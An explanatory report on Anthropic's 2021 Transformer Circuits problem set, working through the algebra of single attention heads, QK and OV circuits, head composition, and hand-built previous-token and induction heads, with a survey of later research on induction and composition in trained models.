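# The Transformer Circuits Exercises: Anthropic's 2021 problem set on writing attention heads by hand

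## What the problem set contains and the algebra it starts from

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that use a very large number of learned weights, or parameters, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those weights what procedure the network carries out, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) was an early attempt to do this for language models at the AI company Anthropic. The paper came with a problem set, which is listed as "Exercises" in the index of the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability articles.

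The set has seven warm-up questions and three exercises, all for pencil and paper. In their research, Elhage and colleagues start from trained weights and look for an algorithm. The exercises reverse this by giving the reader an algorithm and asking for weights that carry it out. The authors explain on the exercises page of the Transformer Circuits Thread that they used such problems to check their own understanding "all the way down to individual parameters, and not blurring over any confusions". A person can follow a diagram of a transformer without knowing which matrix needs a transpose, but is likely to notice that gap when writing out the numbers.

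In Exercise 1, two components that each copy from the previous token combine to copy from two tokens back. Exercises 2 and 3 both build an induction head, which finds what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Exercise 2 does this by computing a position, and Exercise 3 does it by copying information about each token to the next one. The page includes solutions for Exercises 1 and 2, but not for Exercise 3 or the warm-up questions. The answers to the warm-up questions make up the algebra that all three exercises need.

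### Tokens and the residual stream

The first warm-up exercise is to describe the transformer architecture in outline. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it for later layers to read. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines softmax as replacing each score s with e^s divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

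A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the stream vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Exercise 1 uses 16, few enough to write the matrices out in full.

In a standard transformer, attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. The algebra of the exercises leaves out the MLP layers, which is a large omission because they hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters. It also leaves out biases and layer normalization, which matter less because they can be folded into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scaling factor that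 varies with the input.

### A single attention head

An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Textbook equations usually stack the heads into one matrix multiplication, which is efficient to run but harder to reason about, so the second warm-up question asks for one head on its own. Treating heads separately loses no information, because Elhage and colleagues show, by cutting the stacked output matrix into one block per head, that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate outputs.

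Each head has four matrices. With the sizes from Exercise 1, W_Q, W_K and W_V are 4×16, so each turns a 16-number stream vector into a 4-number one. The output matrix W_O (W_out on the exercises page) is 16×4 and turns a 4-number vector into a 16-number one.

Let x_i be the stream vector at position i. The head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i at the position that will receive information, and a key k_j = W_K x_j at every position that might supply it. The dot product of q_i and k_j is the attention score. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) also divide the score by the square root of the head dimension, which here is 2. Elhage and colleagues omit this scaling from their formula, and W_Q can absorb it.

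A language model has to predict the next token without access to it, so a head may use only the current position and earlier ones. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the third token in a text has scores 0, 2 and 1 for the first, second and third positions. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. These weights are the nonzero entries in row 3 of the attention pattern A, where A_ij is how strongly position i attends to position j.

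The remaining steps copy information from the source positions to position i. The head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j at each source position j, averages these vectors using the attention weights to get a result vector r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and writes W_O r_i into the stream at position i.

This answers the next two warm-up questions. W_V controls which part of the source's stream the head reads, and W_O controls which part of the destination's stream it writes to. Their product gives the full map from the source's stream to the destination's. W_Q and W_K alone determine which tokens the head attends to.

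For an example smaller than the exercises' own, suppose the stream has three dimensions and the head has one. W_V is the row (1, 0, 0) and W_O is the column (0, 0, 1). If the head attends fully to a token with stream vector (a, b, c), its value is a and its output is (0, 0, a). The product W_O W_V is a 3×3 matrix with one nonzero entry, a 1 in the third row and first column. That entry's column gives the dimension the head reads from, and its row gives the dimension the head writes to.

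### From four matrices to two

The reader must next rewrite the head using only two products. The query and key never appear except in their dot product, so the score is

(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j.

If x is the matrix whose columns are the stream vectors at all positions, the full attention pattern is

A = softmax(x^T W_Q^T W_K x),

with the softmax taken along each row after the causal mask. On the output side, each A_ij is an ordinary number, so W_O can move inside the sum:

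h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

Elhage and colleagues call W_QK = W_Q^T W_K the QK circuit and W_OV = W_O W_V the OV circuit. (The exercises page writes W_net for W_OV.) The QK circuit determines which positions a head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what the head copies from them and where in the stream it writes the result. Someone designing a head can choose the attention pattern A first and what to copy afterwards, because A mixes positions but not the dimensions of the stream, while W_OV acts on the vector at each position in the same way. Exercise 1 takes the attention pattern as given. The pattern still depends on the text, but if one records the patterns from a run of an attention-only model and holds them fixed, as Elhage and colleagues propose, everything else the model computes is linear in the tokens.

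The order of multiplication differs between papers. Ferrando and colleagues treat stream vectors as rows, so their OV matrix is W_V W_O and their QK matrix is W_Q W_K^T. The matrices are the same up to a transpose.

The individual matrices, by contrast, are partly arbitrary. For any rotation R of the 4-dimensional query and key space, replacing W_Q by R W_Q and W_K by R W_K changes the product to W_Q^T R^T R W_K. This still equals W_Q^T W_K, because a rotation satisfies R^T R = Id, the identity matrix. *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) spells out this step in the same notation. Similarly, for any invertible 4×4 matrix M, replacing W_V by M W_V and W_O by W_O M^(-1) leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product is identifiable from the head's output. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation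 Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a converse, that if an attention layer's matrices have full rank and its heads have distinct QK products, different weights can give the same QK and OV products only through invertible changes of this kind.

Rotary position embedding, a common design, rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. This rotation happens between W_Q and W_K, where R would have to cancel. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this restricts the rotations one can insert, though multiplying W_Q by a number and dividing W_K by the same number still leaves the attention scores unchanged. Rotary embedding does not affect the freedom between W_V and W_O.

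The printed solutions give the matrices the authors consider most straightforward. A reader's own W_Q and W_K can look entirely different and still be right, so anyone checking their answers needs to compare the matrix products instead of the individual matrices.

### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output. W_OV is a 16×16 matrix, but its rank is at most 4 because everything it transmits passes through a 4-number value vector. Stream vectors in a subspace of at least 12 dimensions therefore have no effect on what the head copies, and the head's output always lies in the same 4-dimensional subspace. W_QK is also 16×16 with rank at most 4, for the same reason.

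W_V and W_O hold 64 weights each, 128 in total, but the free choice of the 4×4 matrix M makes 16 of those redundant. Their product therefore has 256 entries but only 112 degrees of freedom. The constraint is tighter in trained models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, reports that GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a 768-dimensional stream and 64-dimensional heads, so each product has 589,824 entries and rank at most 64. Wang adds that the effective rank is often far smaller.

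A low rank lets many heads share one stream, since two heads can write to separate subspaces. It also raises the question of when one head reads what another wrote.

### Reading another head's output

The last warm-up question concerns the product W_V^2 W_O^1, in which the superscripts number the heads and are not powers. Head 1 sits in an earlier layer and adds W_O^1 r to the stream at some position, where r is its result vector. When head 2 computes its value there, it gets

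W_V^2 (x + W_O^1 r) = W_V^2 x + W_V^2 W_O^1 r.

W_V^2 W_O^1 is the map from head 1's result to head 2's value. With the dimensions in Exercise 1, it is a 4×4 matrix. If it is zero, head 2's values contain nothing that head 1 wrote.

The singular values measure how strongly head 1's output passes to head 2. Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation, and the singular values are the stretch factors. There is one nonzero singular value for each independent direction that passes from head 1 to head 2, and its size is the gain along that direction. In the three-dimensional example, where head 1 writes along the third axis, a second head with W_V = (0, 0, 1) gives a singular value of 1, and one with W_V = (0, 1, 0) gives 0. A head with W_V = (0, 0.6, 0.8) gives 0.8, the cosine of the angle between the direction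 head 1 writes and the direction head 2 reads.

The singular values of W_V^2 W_O^1 depend on how head 1's weights are scaled. Multiplying head 1's W_V by 10 and dividing its W_O by 10 leaves the head's behavior unchanged but divides every singular value of the product by 10. Only the number of nonzero singular values does not change under this kind of rescaling. Their sizes are meaningful for heads written by hand to a common scale, but mean rather little for trained weights.

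Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, remove the scale by replacing each weight matrix with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. The singular values are then the cosines of the angles between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace the other reads from, and the sum of their squares ranges from 0 to the head dimension.

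Elhage and colleagues instead use the full products. Their composition score for values is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of W_OV^2 W_OV^1, divided by the Frobenius norms of both factors. Rescaling inside a head doesn't change the score. Wang proves that if one head's subspace points in a random direction, the squared score averages 1/d for a d-dimensional stream. The score expected by chance is therefore roughly 0.25 in the exercises' 16 dimensions and 0.036 in GPT-2 small, so a small score can still be well above chance.

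The two methods differ in whether they treat gain as part of the signal. Yamagiwa and colleagues object that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score. In a small two-layer model, their measure identified both expected connections to the strongest induction head, while the composition score identified one. Wang keeps the gains deliberately, because they reflect how strongly a head transmits along each direction. This difference hardly matters for matrices of zeros and ones, like those in the Exercise 1 solution, because every direction in use has the same gain.

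### Three kinds of composition

Head 2 can read head 1's output through its query, key or value matrix. In Q-composition the output enters head 2's queries, and in K-composition it enters the keys; both change where head 2 attends. In V-composition it enters the values and changes what information head 2 moves. V-composition joins the two heads into what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, which has its own attention pattern and OV matrix.

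The products that test for Q- and K-composition come from expanding head 2's attention score. Write o_i for what head 1 added at position i and x_i for the rest of the stream:

(x_i + o_i)^T W_QK^2 (x_j + o_j) = x_i^T W_QK^2 x_j + x_i^T W_QK^2 o_j + o_i^T W_QK^2 x_j + o_i^T W_QK^2 o_j.

In the term x_i^T W_QK^2 o_j, head 1 contributes only to the key. Since o_j is W_OV^1 times an average of stream vectors, the matrix to examine is W_QK^2 W_OV^1. In the term o_i^T W_QK^2 x_j, head 1 contributes only to the query, which gives (W_QK^2)^T W_OV^1. In the final term, it contributes to both. Wang explains that these larger products are better tests than W_K^2 W_O^1 or W_Q^2 W_O^1, which would follow the pattern of the warm-up question, because head 2's keys may contain a direction that its queries never match. Such a direction has no effect on attention, even though W_K^2 includes it in full.

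The order of the matrices in these products matters, and Elhage and colleagues made a mistake with it themselves. They had written a software library that reordered matrix chains to save time. Reordering preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, since AB and BA share them, but it can change the Frobenius norm. As a result, one diagram in the paper showed less composition than the model contained, and they later published a correction.

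The main use Elhage and colleagues found for composition in small models is the induction head. If "Mr Dursley" has already appeared in a text and the current token is "Mr", an induction head attends to the token after the earlier "Mr" and raises the probability of "Dursley". If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the start of the text and contributes almost nothing. In their models, these heads appeared only when there were at least two attention layers. The heads also worked on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together could not have helped.

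## Exercises 1 and 3: joining two attention heads

Exercises 1 and 3 both start with a previous-token head, which copies part of one token's stream vector to the next token. A head in the next layer reads the copy, through its values in Exercise 1 (V-composition) and through its keys in Exercise 3 (K-composition). The same first head works for both, so this report covers Exercise 3 before Exercise 2. This section takes the previous-token attention pattern as given, because finding the W_Q and W_K that produce it is part of Exercise 2.

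### Exercise 1: copying from two tokens back

According to the exercises page of the Transformer Circuits Thread, small transformers often have several heads that attend to the previous token but none that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is because two previous-token heads in a row may already supply whatever is useful from two tokens back. The reader has to build such a pair.

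Number the 16 stream dimensions from 0 to 15. Part (a) asks for a head 1 that copies dimensions 0–3 of the token it attends to into dimensions 8–11 of the current token. With W_O transposed to save space, the matrices are:

```
W_V^1     =  1000 0000 0000 0000
             0100 0000 0000 0000
             0010 0000 0000 0000
             0001 0000 0000 0000

(W_O^1)^T =  0000 0000 1000 0000
             0000 0000 0100 0000
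             0000 0000 0010 0000
             0000 0000 0001 0000
```

In part (b), head 2 has to copy three more dimensions from the previous token and one dimension from two tokens ago. Many answers are correct. One is to read dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 and write them to 12–15:

```
W_V^2     =  0000 1000 0000 0000
             0000 0100 0000 0000
             0000 0010 0000 0000
             0000 0000 1000 0000

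(W_O^2)^T =  0000 0000 0000 1000
             0000 0000 0000 0100
             0000 0000 0000 0010
             0000 0000 0000 0001
```

The last row of W_V^2 joins the two heads, because dimension 8 is one of the places where head 1 puts its copy.

The answer to part (c) is two OV matrices, each 16×16 with four 1s. In (row, column) notation, W_OV^1 has 1s at (8,0), (9,1), (10,2) and (11,3), and W_OV^2 has them at (12,4), (13,5), (14,6) and (15,8).

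The task in part (d) is to compute the product W_OV^2 W_OV^1. Only dimension 8 is both an output of head 1 and an input of head 2, so the product has a single 1, in row 15 and column 0. If dimension 0 holds 5, 7, 2 and 9 at four successive tokens, head 1 copies the 7 from the second token into dimension 8 of the third. Head 2 then copies it from there into dimension 15 of the fourth. The fourth token therefore holds a number from two tokens back, although neither head attended that far.

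Part (d) also asks for the sum W_OV^2 Id + Id W_OV^1. Both this sum and the product come from multiplying out the two layers. Let A⊗W stand for the operation that mixes positions according to A and applies W to each stream vector. Each layer adds its head's output to the existing stream, so the two layers together are

(Id + A^2⊗W_OV^2)(Id + A^1⊗W_OV^1) = Id + A^1⊗W_OV^1 + A^2⊗W_OV^2 + (A^2 A^1)⊗(W_OV^2 W_OV^1).

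The Id term is the original stream, and the next two terms are the heads acting separately. Here both heads have the same previous-token pattern P, so these two terms merge into P⊗(W_OV^1 + W_OV^2), the one-token copy. The last term is the virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is P times P, which for four tokens is:

```
P =  1 0 0 0      P·P =  1 0 0 0
     1 0 0 0             1 0 0 0
     0 1 0 0             1 0 0 0
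     0 0 1 0             0 1 0 0
```

The first token has no predecessor, so it can attend only to itself. From the third row on, P·P attends two tokens back. Multiplying softer patterns spreads attention over more tokens. For example, if both heads put 0.9 of their attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one, the virtual head puts 0.81 two tokens back, 0.18 one token back and 0.01 on the current token.

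Transformer Circuits Exercises describes the two heads as using 7/8 of their capacity for one task and 1/8 for another. Each value vector has four numbers, so the pair has eight channels. Seven carry something from the previous token (dimensions 0–3 through head 1 and 4–6 through head 2), and the eighth carries a number from two tokens back. However, the sum W_OV^1 + W_OV^2 contains eight 1s. The extra one, at (15,8), copies whatever the previous token had in dimension 8 before head 1 wrote there. If dimension 8 starts empty, this entry copies nothing and the count of seven is right. Otherwise, head 2 receives the sum of the old content and the copied number, and cannot separate them.

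A dedicated head could copy four numbers from two tokens back, but it would have no capacity left for anything else. Virtual heads suit smaller tasks, and there are many of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and, by Yamagiwa and colleagues' count, 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

### Exercise 3: an induction head from a previous-token head

Exercise 3 concerns models whose value vectors carry no information about position. These include models with rotary embedding and Elhage and colleagues' models, which added position signals only just before multiplying by W_Q and W_K. Heads in such models can attend based on position, but they cannot copy a token's position to another token, which the algorithm in Exercise 2 requires. Exercise 1 provides half of a solution.

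Let dimensions 0–3 hold a one-hot code for the token, meaning a vector with a single 1: A is (1,0,0,0), B is (0,1,0,0), C is (0,0,1,0), and a start token S is (0,0,0,1). Head 1 is the same as in Exercise 1. After it has run, every position holds its own token's code in dimensions 0–3 and its predecessor's code in dimensions 8–11. Head 2 needs a query that reads the current token and a key that reads the stored predecessor. In 4×4 blocks,

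W_Q^2 = 10 × [Id 0 0 0] and W_K^2 = [0 0 Id 0].

The score is 10 if the source token's predecessor matches the current token, and 0 otherwise. On the text "A B C A", with the start token in front, the final A gives these results:

| Source token | Stored predecessor | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 0 | 0.00005 |
| A | S | 0 | 0.00005 |
| B | A | 10 | 0.9998 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.00005 |
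| A | C | 0 | 0.00005 |

Head 2 attends to B, the token that followed the earlier A. The factor of 10 sharpens the softmax. With a factor of 1, B would get a weight of only 0.40. Without the start token, the first A would attend to itself and store A as its own predecessor, and the final A would split its attention equally between the first A and B.

The exercise ends here because it covers only where head 2 attends. To complete the induction head, one can set W_V^2 = [Id 0 0 0] and let W_O^2 write the result to dimensions 12–15. Head 2 then copies B's code to the final position. If the unembedding matrix converts those dimensions into token scores, B becomes the most likely next token. This design has no V-composition, since W_V^2 reads nothing that head 1 wrote.

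Without head 1, head 2 in Exercise 1 would still attend to the same place but would lose one of its four numbers. In Exercise 3, removing head 1 would make every key zero, so head 2 would spread its attention evenly over the text.

This minimal design has some weaknesses. In "A B A C A", both B and C follow an A, so the head predicts them equally, even though C is more recent. If the current token is new, all attention scores are zero and the head copies an average of everything so far, whereas trained heads attend to the start token.

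*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers of one attention head each, with no MLP layers, are enough for the basic induction task. As in the solution above, the first layer needs only relative position, and the second needs only the match between tokens.

### Why one layer is not enough

A single head cannot easily do this job because B's key would have to reflect that A came before it, and in the first layer B's stream vector contains only B. Adding more heads could conceivably get around the problem, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that the number or size of the heads would have to grow with the length of the text.

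The proof turns the task into a communication problem. Alice has a string of k bits, Bob has a number i, and Bob must work out Alice's i-th bit from a single message she sends him. A standard result says her message needs at least k bits, since she doesn't know which bit Bob wants. Suppose a one-layer transformer can do induction. Alice and Bob write a text in which her bits alternate with tokens chosen by Bob, who puts a question mark just before bit i and zeros before the others. The text ends with another question mark, so the transformer outputs the token that followed the earlier one, which is the bit Bob needs.

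In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all tokens, which splits into a part that depends only on Alice's tokens and a part that depends only on Bob's. Alice can therefore send a summary of her part whose length is proportional to heads × dimension × bits of precision. That product must be at least proportional to k, and so to the length of the text. The argument fails with two layers, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's positions contain information about Bob's tokens. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the text's length.

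The theorem is about growth, and it doesn't rule out every one-layer model of realistic size. Elhage and colleagues' models typically had 12 heads, 768 stream dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the product of heads, dimensions and bits is about 147,000, far more than 2,048. The evidence that real one-layer models fail comes separately, from experiments. For example, Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained one-layer models with 16 heads and found almost no induction on 512-token texts, while matched two-layer models learned it within roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps.

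Two layers are still enough for a harder version of the task, in which the head must match several preceding tokens instead of one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves this for any number of tokens.

### What the 2021 two-layer model did

Elhage and colleagues compared the theory with a trained two-layer attention-only model. They computed composition scores for every pair of heads and subtracted the score expected by chance. The only composition that stood out was K-composition between one first-layer head and several induction heads in the second layer. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back.

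They also checked whether this K-composition matched identical tokens, as the theory requires. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves has positive eigenvalues. In the hand-built solution, W_QK^2 W_OV^1 is 10 times the identity on dimensions 0–3, so its four nonzero eigenvalues are all 10. The corresponding matrices for the trained induction heads also had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, which a high composition score alone would not guarantee.

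"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tests virtual heads with an ablation, which removes part of a model's computation to measure how much worse the model performs. All runs use the same fixed attention patterns. The first run saves each head's output without adding it to the stream, so only the token embeddings reach the prediction. The second run adds the saved outputs, which includes the effect of single heads, and another round includes the effect of pairs. Pairs improved the predictions only slightly more, so the paper concludes that virtual heads matter little in this model, though it speculates that larger models might use them more. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the test doesn't measure Q- or K-composition.

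The ablation is better evidence on this point than the scores. In Exercise 1, each OV matrix has a Frobenius norm of 2 and their product has a norm of 1, so the composition score is 1/(2×2) = 0.25, which is roughly the score expected by chance in 16 dimensions. On Yamagiwa and colleagues' subspace measure, the heads score 1 because they share one dimension, and two random 4-dimensional subspaces of a 16-dimensional stream also score 1 on average. Both measures would therefore fail to detect a virtual head that works perfectly but carries a single number. The pair in Exercise 3 has a composition score of 0.5, because head 2's keys read everything that head 1 writes.

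The same matrices show how the reordering bug in Elhage and colleagues' software could hide composition. In Exercise 1, moving W_V^1 from the end of the product to the front puts it next to W_O^2. Head 1 reads none of the dimensions that head 2 writes, so the reordered product is zero and the score falls from 0.25 to 0. In Exercise 3, the reordered product has the same norm as the correct one. Similarly, in the corrected diagram of the trained model, K-composition with the previous-token head remained as important as before, but two of the induction heads also turned out to read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

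### Composition in later models

A trained model can use more heads than the pair in Exercise 3. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model to label images from examples. The model developed three previous-token heads and several induction heads, and each previous-token head could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The strongest induction head reached 98% accuracy on its own, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the others made up for it. Testing heads by removing them one at a time can therefore badly underestimate what each one does.

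Catruna and Radoi studied induction in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The query in Exercise 3 reads the current token, but in these models a mask hides that token, and every masked position has the same embedding. The models instead use Q- and K-composition together. A first-layer head writes the neighbouring token's identity at both the masked position and the source, and the induction head matches the two copies. In six models, this match contributed 2.7 to 8.3 to the attention score, while every other contribution stayed below 2.4. A score advantage of 2.7 multiplies a source's attention weight relative to its competitors by about 15, and an advantage of 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

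These models also had weaker heads that attended two tokens away, although Exercise 1 describes small models as lacking such heads. Removing one of them reduced the log-probability gain from repeated text by 0.4 to 0.7 nats (natural-log units), while removing a head that attends to an adjacent token reduced it by about 2 nats.

The mechanism in Exercise 3 also appears in much larger models. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Previous-token heads had marked the first "Sally" with features, which are directions in the model's activity that researchers can interpret, meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". But the heads that then copied "Sally" attended more broadly, to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular.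 When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found both literal and "fuzzy" induction heads in the same model. One head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the vowel sound instead of the token. Although its matching was fuzzy, the head copied the line break just as the OV circuit of a literal induction head would.

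The evidence on V-composition is more mixed. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Reduced to a fixed six-token template, this task needed only one layer with two heads. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other raised the correct name relative to the wrong one. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and removed the first head's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. By these numbers, the values mattered far more than the keys, although the abstract describes the composition as primarily query-key. However, the task has only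 60 possible sequences, and every training batch included all of them.

GPT-2 small, which learned from ordinary text, also uses V-composition for this task. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced its circuit by intervening on individual connections and found that heads detecting the repeated name feed into the values of heads suppressing it. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, later recovered this connection without interventions, by passing credit for the prediction backward through the model. The two types of detecting head appeared among the value inputs of the suppressing heads in 95% and 96% of cases, with median ranks of 1 and 2. Their method also recovered the K-composition link from previous-token heads to induction heads in 98% of cases. These rankings exclude the first layer, whose components receive high credit on any text.

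Weights alone have been a poor way to find such links. Of the 20 strongest output-to-value connections that Yamagiwa and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, only one joined two heads with known roles. Many of the others led to a head that mostly attends to its own position.

A small total effect, like the one Elhage and colleagues measured for virtual heads, can also result from larger effects that cancel out. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports that paths through heads in two different blocks of an image-recognition transformer made positive and negative contributions of similar size, which left a small net result. These paths are not strictly virtual heads, so the finding is only a reason for caution about the 2021 result.

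No one has measured how important virtual heads are in models as large as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues designed their method to trace one layer of attention at a time, which excludes chains.

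## Exercise 2: finding a token by computing its position

Exercise 2 builds an induction head that computes the position of the token it attends to. When the current token is A, head 1 finds an earlier A and copies its position to the current token. Head 2 adds one to that position and attends to the token that followed the earlier A. The exercises page of the Transformer Circuits Thread calls this "pointer arithmetic". In programming, a pointer is a stored memory address, and adding one to it gives the address of the next item. The exercise also shows how to make a previous-token head, which Exercises 1 and 3 need.

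### Position vectors

The exercise assumes that the model adds a vector to each token's embedding that depends only on the token's position n. The vector consists of pairs (cos αn, sin αn), each with its own frequency α. Each pair is a point on a circle that moves by the angle α with every token, like the hand of a clock. Pairs with a large α separate neighbouring positions, while those with a small α separate distant ones.

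The dot product of two such pairs, at positions n and m, is

cos αn cos αm + sin αn sin αm = cos α(n−m),

which depends only on the distance between them. With several frequencies α_k, the position match at distance d is M(d) = Σ_k cos α_k d. (If the pairs have different magnitudes λ_k, each term also gets a weight of λ_k².) The examples below use frequencies of π/8 and π/2, with all magnitudes set to 1:

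| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/8 alone | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.71 | −0.92 | −1 |
| π/8 and π/2 | 2 | 0.92 | −0.29 | 0.38 | 1 | −0.38 | −1.71 | −0.92 | 0 |

### Parts (a) to (c): matching content or position

Part (a) asks for a head that attends to tokens with similar content to the current one, including the current token itself. Let C be the matrix whose rows are the first four principal components of the content embedding, the perpendicular directions along which token embeddings vary most. The solution is W_Q = W_K = C, so the score is the dot product of the two tokens' content in those four directions. The matching is loose because many tokens can look alike in four dimensions, and a longer vector pointing the same way scores higher than an exact copy.

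In part (b), the head has to attend to its own position. Let P be the matrix whose rows read out the position pairs, in the order u_0^cos, u_0^sin, u_1^cos, u_1^sin. Setting W_Q = W_K = P gives the score M(n−m), which is largest at m = n.

Part (c) moves this peak back by one token. Rotating a position pair by −α turns the vector for position n into the vector for position n−1. The rotation matrices for one step back and one step forward are:

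```
R_back =   cos α   sin α       R_fwd =  cos α  −sin α
          −sin α   cos α                sin α   cos α
```

Each pair needs a rotation by its own α, so the full matrix has one rotation block per frequency. With W_Q = R_back P and W_K = P, the score becomes M(n−1−m), which peaks at m = n−1, making this a previous-token head. Rotating by two steps would give a head that attends two tokens back, so the architecture allows a dedicated head for this, although Exercise 1 doesn't use one.

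The choice of frequencies affects how precisely the head attends. Suppose the text has eight tokens and W_Q includes a factor of 10 to sharpen the softmax. With π/8 as the only frequency, the last token puts about half of its attention on the previous token, because that token's neighbors score nearly as high. Adding a second frequency, π/2, raises this to more than 99.9%.

### Parts (d) to (f): storing a position and adding one

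The head in part (a) can't yet serve as head 1, because the current token always matches itself. Part (d) therefore allows queries and keys of eight dimensions and combines the content match with a negative position match. Stacking the rows of the two matrices gives

W_Q = [C; βP] and W_K = [C; −P],

so the score is the content match minus β M(n−m). The parameter β sets how strongly the head avoids its own position.

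In part (e), this head copies part of the position embedding. W_V reads the embedding's eight largest dimensions, which cover four frequencies, and W_O writes them along new directions v_0, v_1 and so on. This keeps the copy separate from the current token's own position vector.

In part (f), head 2 reads the position that head 1 copied and rotates it forward. Its weights are W_Q = R_fwd V and W_K = P, where the rows of V are the new directions. If head 1 copied position c, the score at position m is M(m−c−1), which peaks at m = c+1. The keys are the tokens' own positions, so head 1 affects head 2 only through head 2's queries (Q-composition).

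### The algorithm on "A B C A"

Number the tokens from 0 to 3, and let two identical tokens have a content match of 20 and different tokens a match of 0. Set β to 5 and give head 2's queries a factor of 10. Two frequencies are enough for such a short text. At the final A, the two heads produce these results:

| Position | Token | Head 1 score | Head 1 attention | Head 2 score | Head 2 attention |
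|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 18.1 | 0.9997 | 9.2 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | B | 1.5 | below 0.00001 | 20.0 | 0.99996 |
| 2 | C | −4.6 | below 0.00001 | 9.2 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | A | 10.0 | 0.0003 | −2.9 | below 0.00001 |

Both A's match the current token, but the later one is the current token, so the penalty lowers its score by 10. Head 1 therefore copies the vector for position 0, which is (1, 0) in both pairs. Head 2 rotates the π/2 pair to (0, 1) and the π/8 pair to (0.92, 0.38), which gives the vector for position 1, where B is. An OV circuit like the one that completes Exercise 3 can then copy B's identity to the final position.

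### Where the method breaks

The cases below are calculations from the formulas above, and not observations of trained models.

The most serious problem occurs when the current token has appeared more than once before. Suppose it is at position 10, with earlier copies at positions 0 and 4, and the only frequency is π/8. The copies match equally well and have equal position penalties, so head 1 averages their position vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to get (0.5, 0.5). This points in the same direction as the vector for position 2. After the rotation, head 2 attends most to position 3, whose token followed neither copy. Its score there (before any sharpening factor) is 0.71, compared with only 0.50 at positions 1 and 5, the two correct positions.

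Head 2's score is the average of M(m−c−1) over the copies c, so each copy contributes a bump centred on the token after it. A slow wave gives wide bumps, which here merge into one. Higher frequencies help by making the bumps narrower. Adding π/2 gives scores of 1.5 at positions 1 and 5 and −0.29 at position 3. This frequency works so well here partly because the copies are four tokens apart. If they were at positions 0 and 2, their π/2 vectors would cancel, and the model would need another frequency, such as π, to separate the right answers from the token between them.

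The K-composition head in Exercise 3 compares the current token with each stored predecessor separately, so it only splits its attention between the two right answers. Pointer arithmetic does the averaging before the match, so even with many frequencies, two copies roughly halve the height of each peak, and more copies lower it further.

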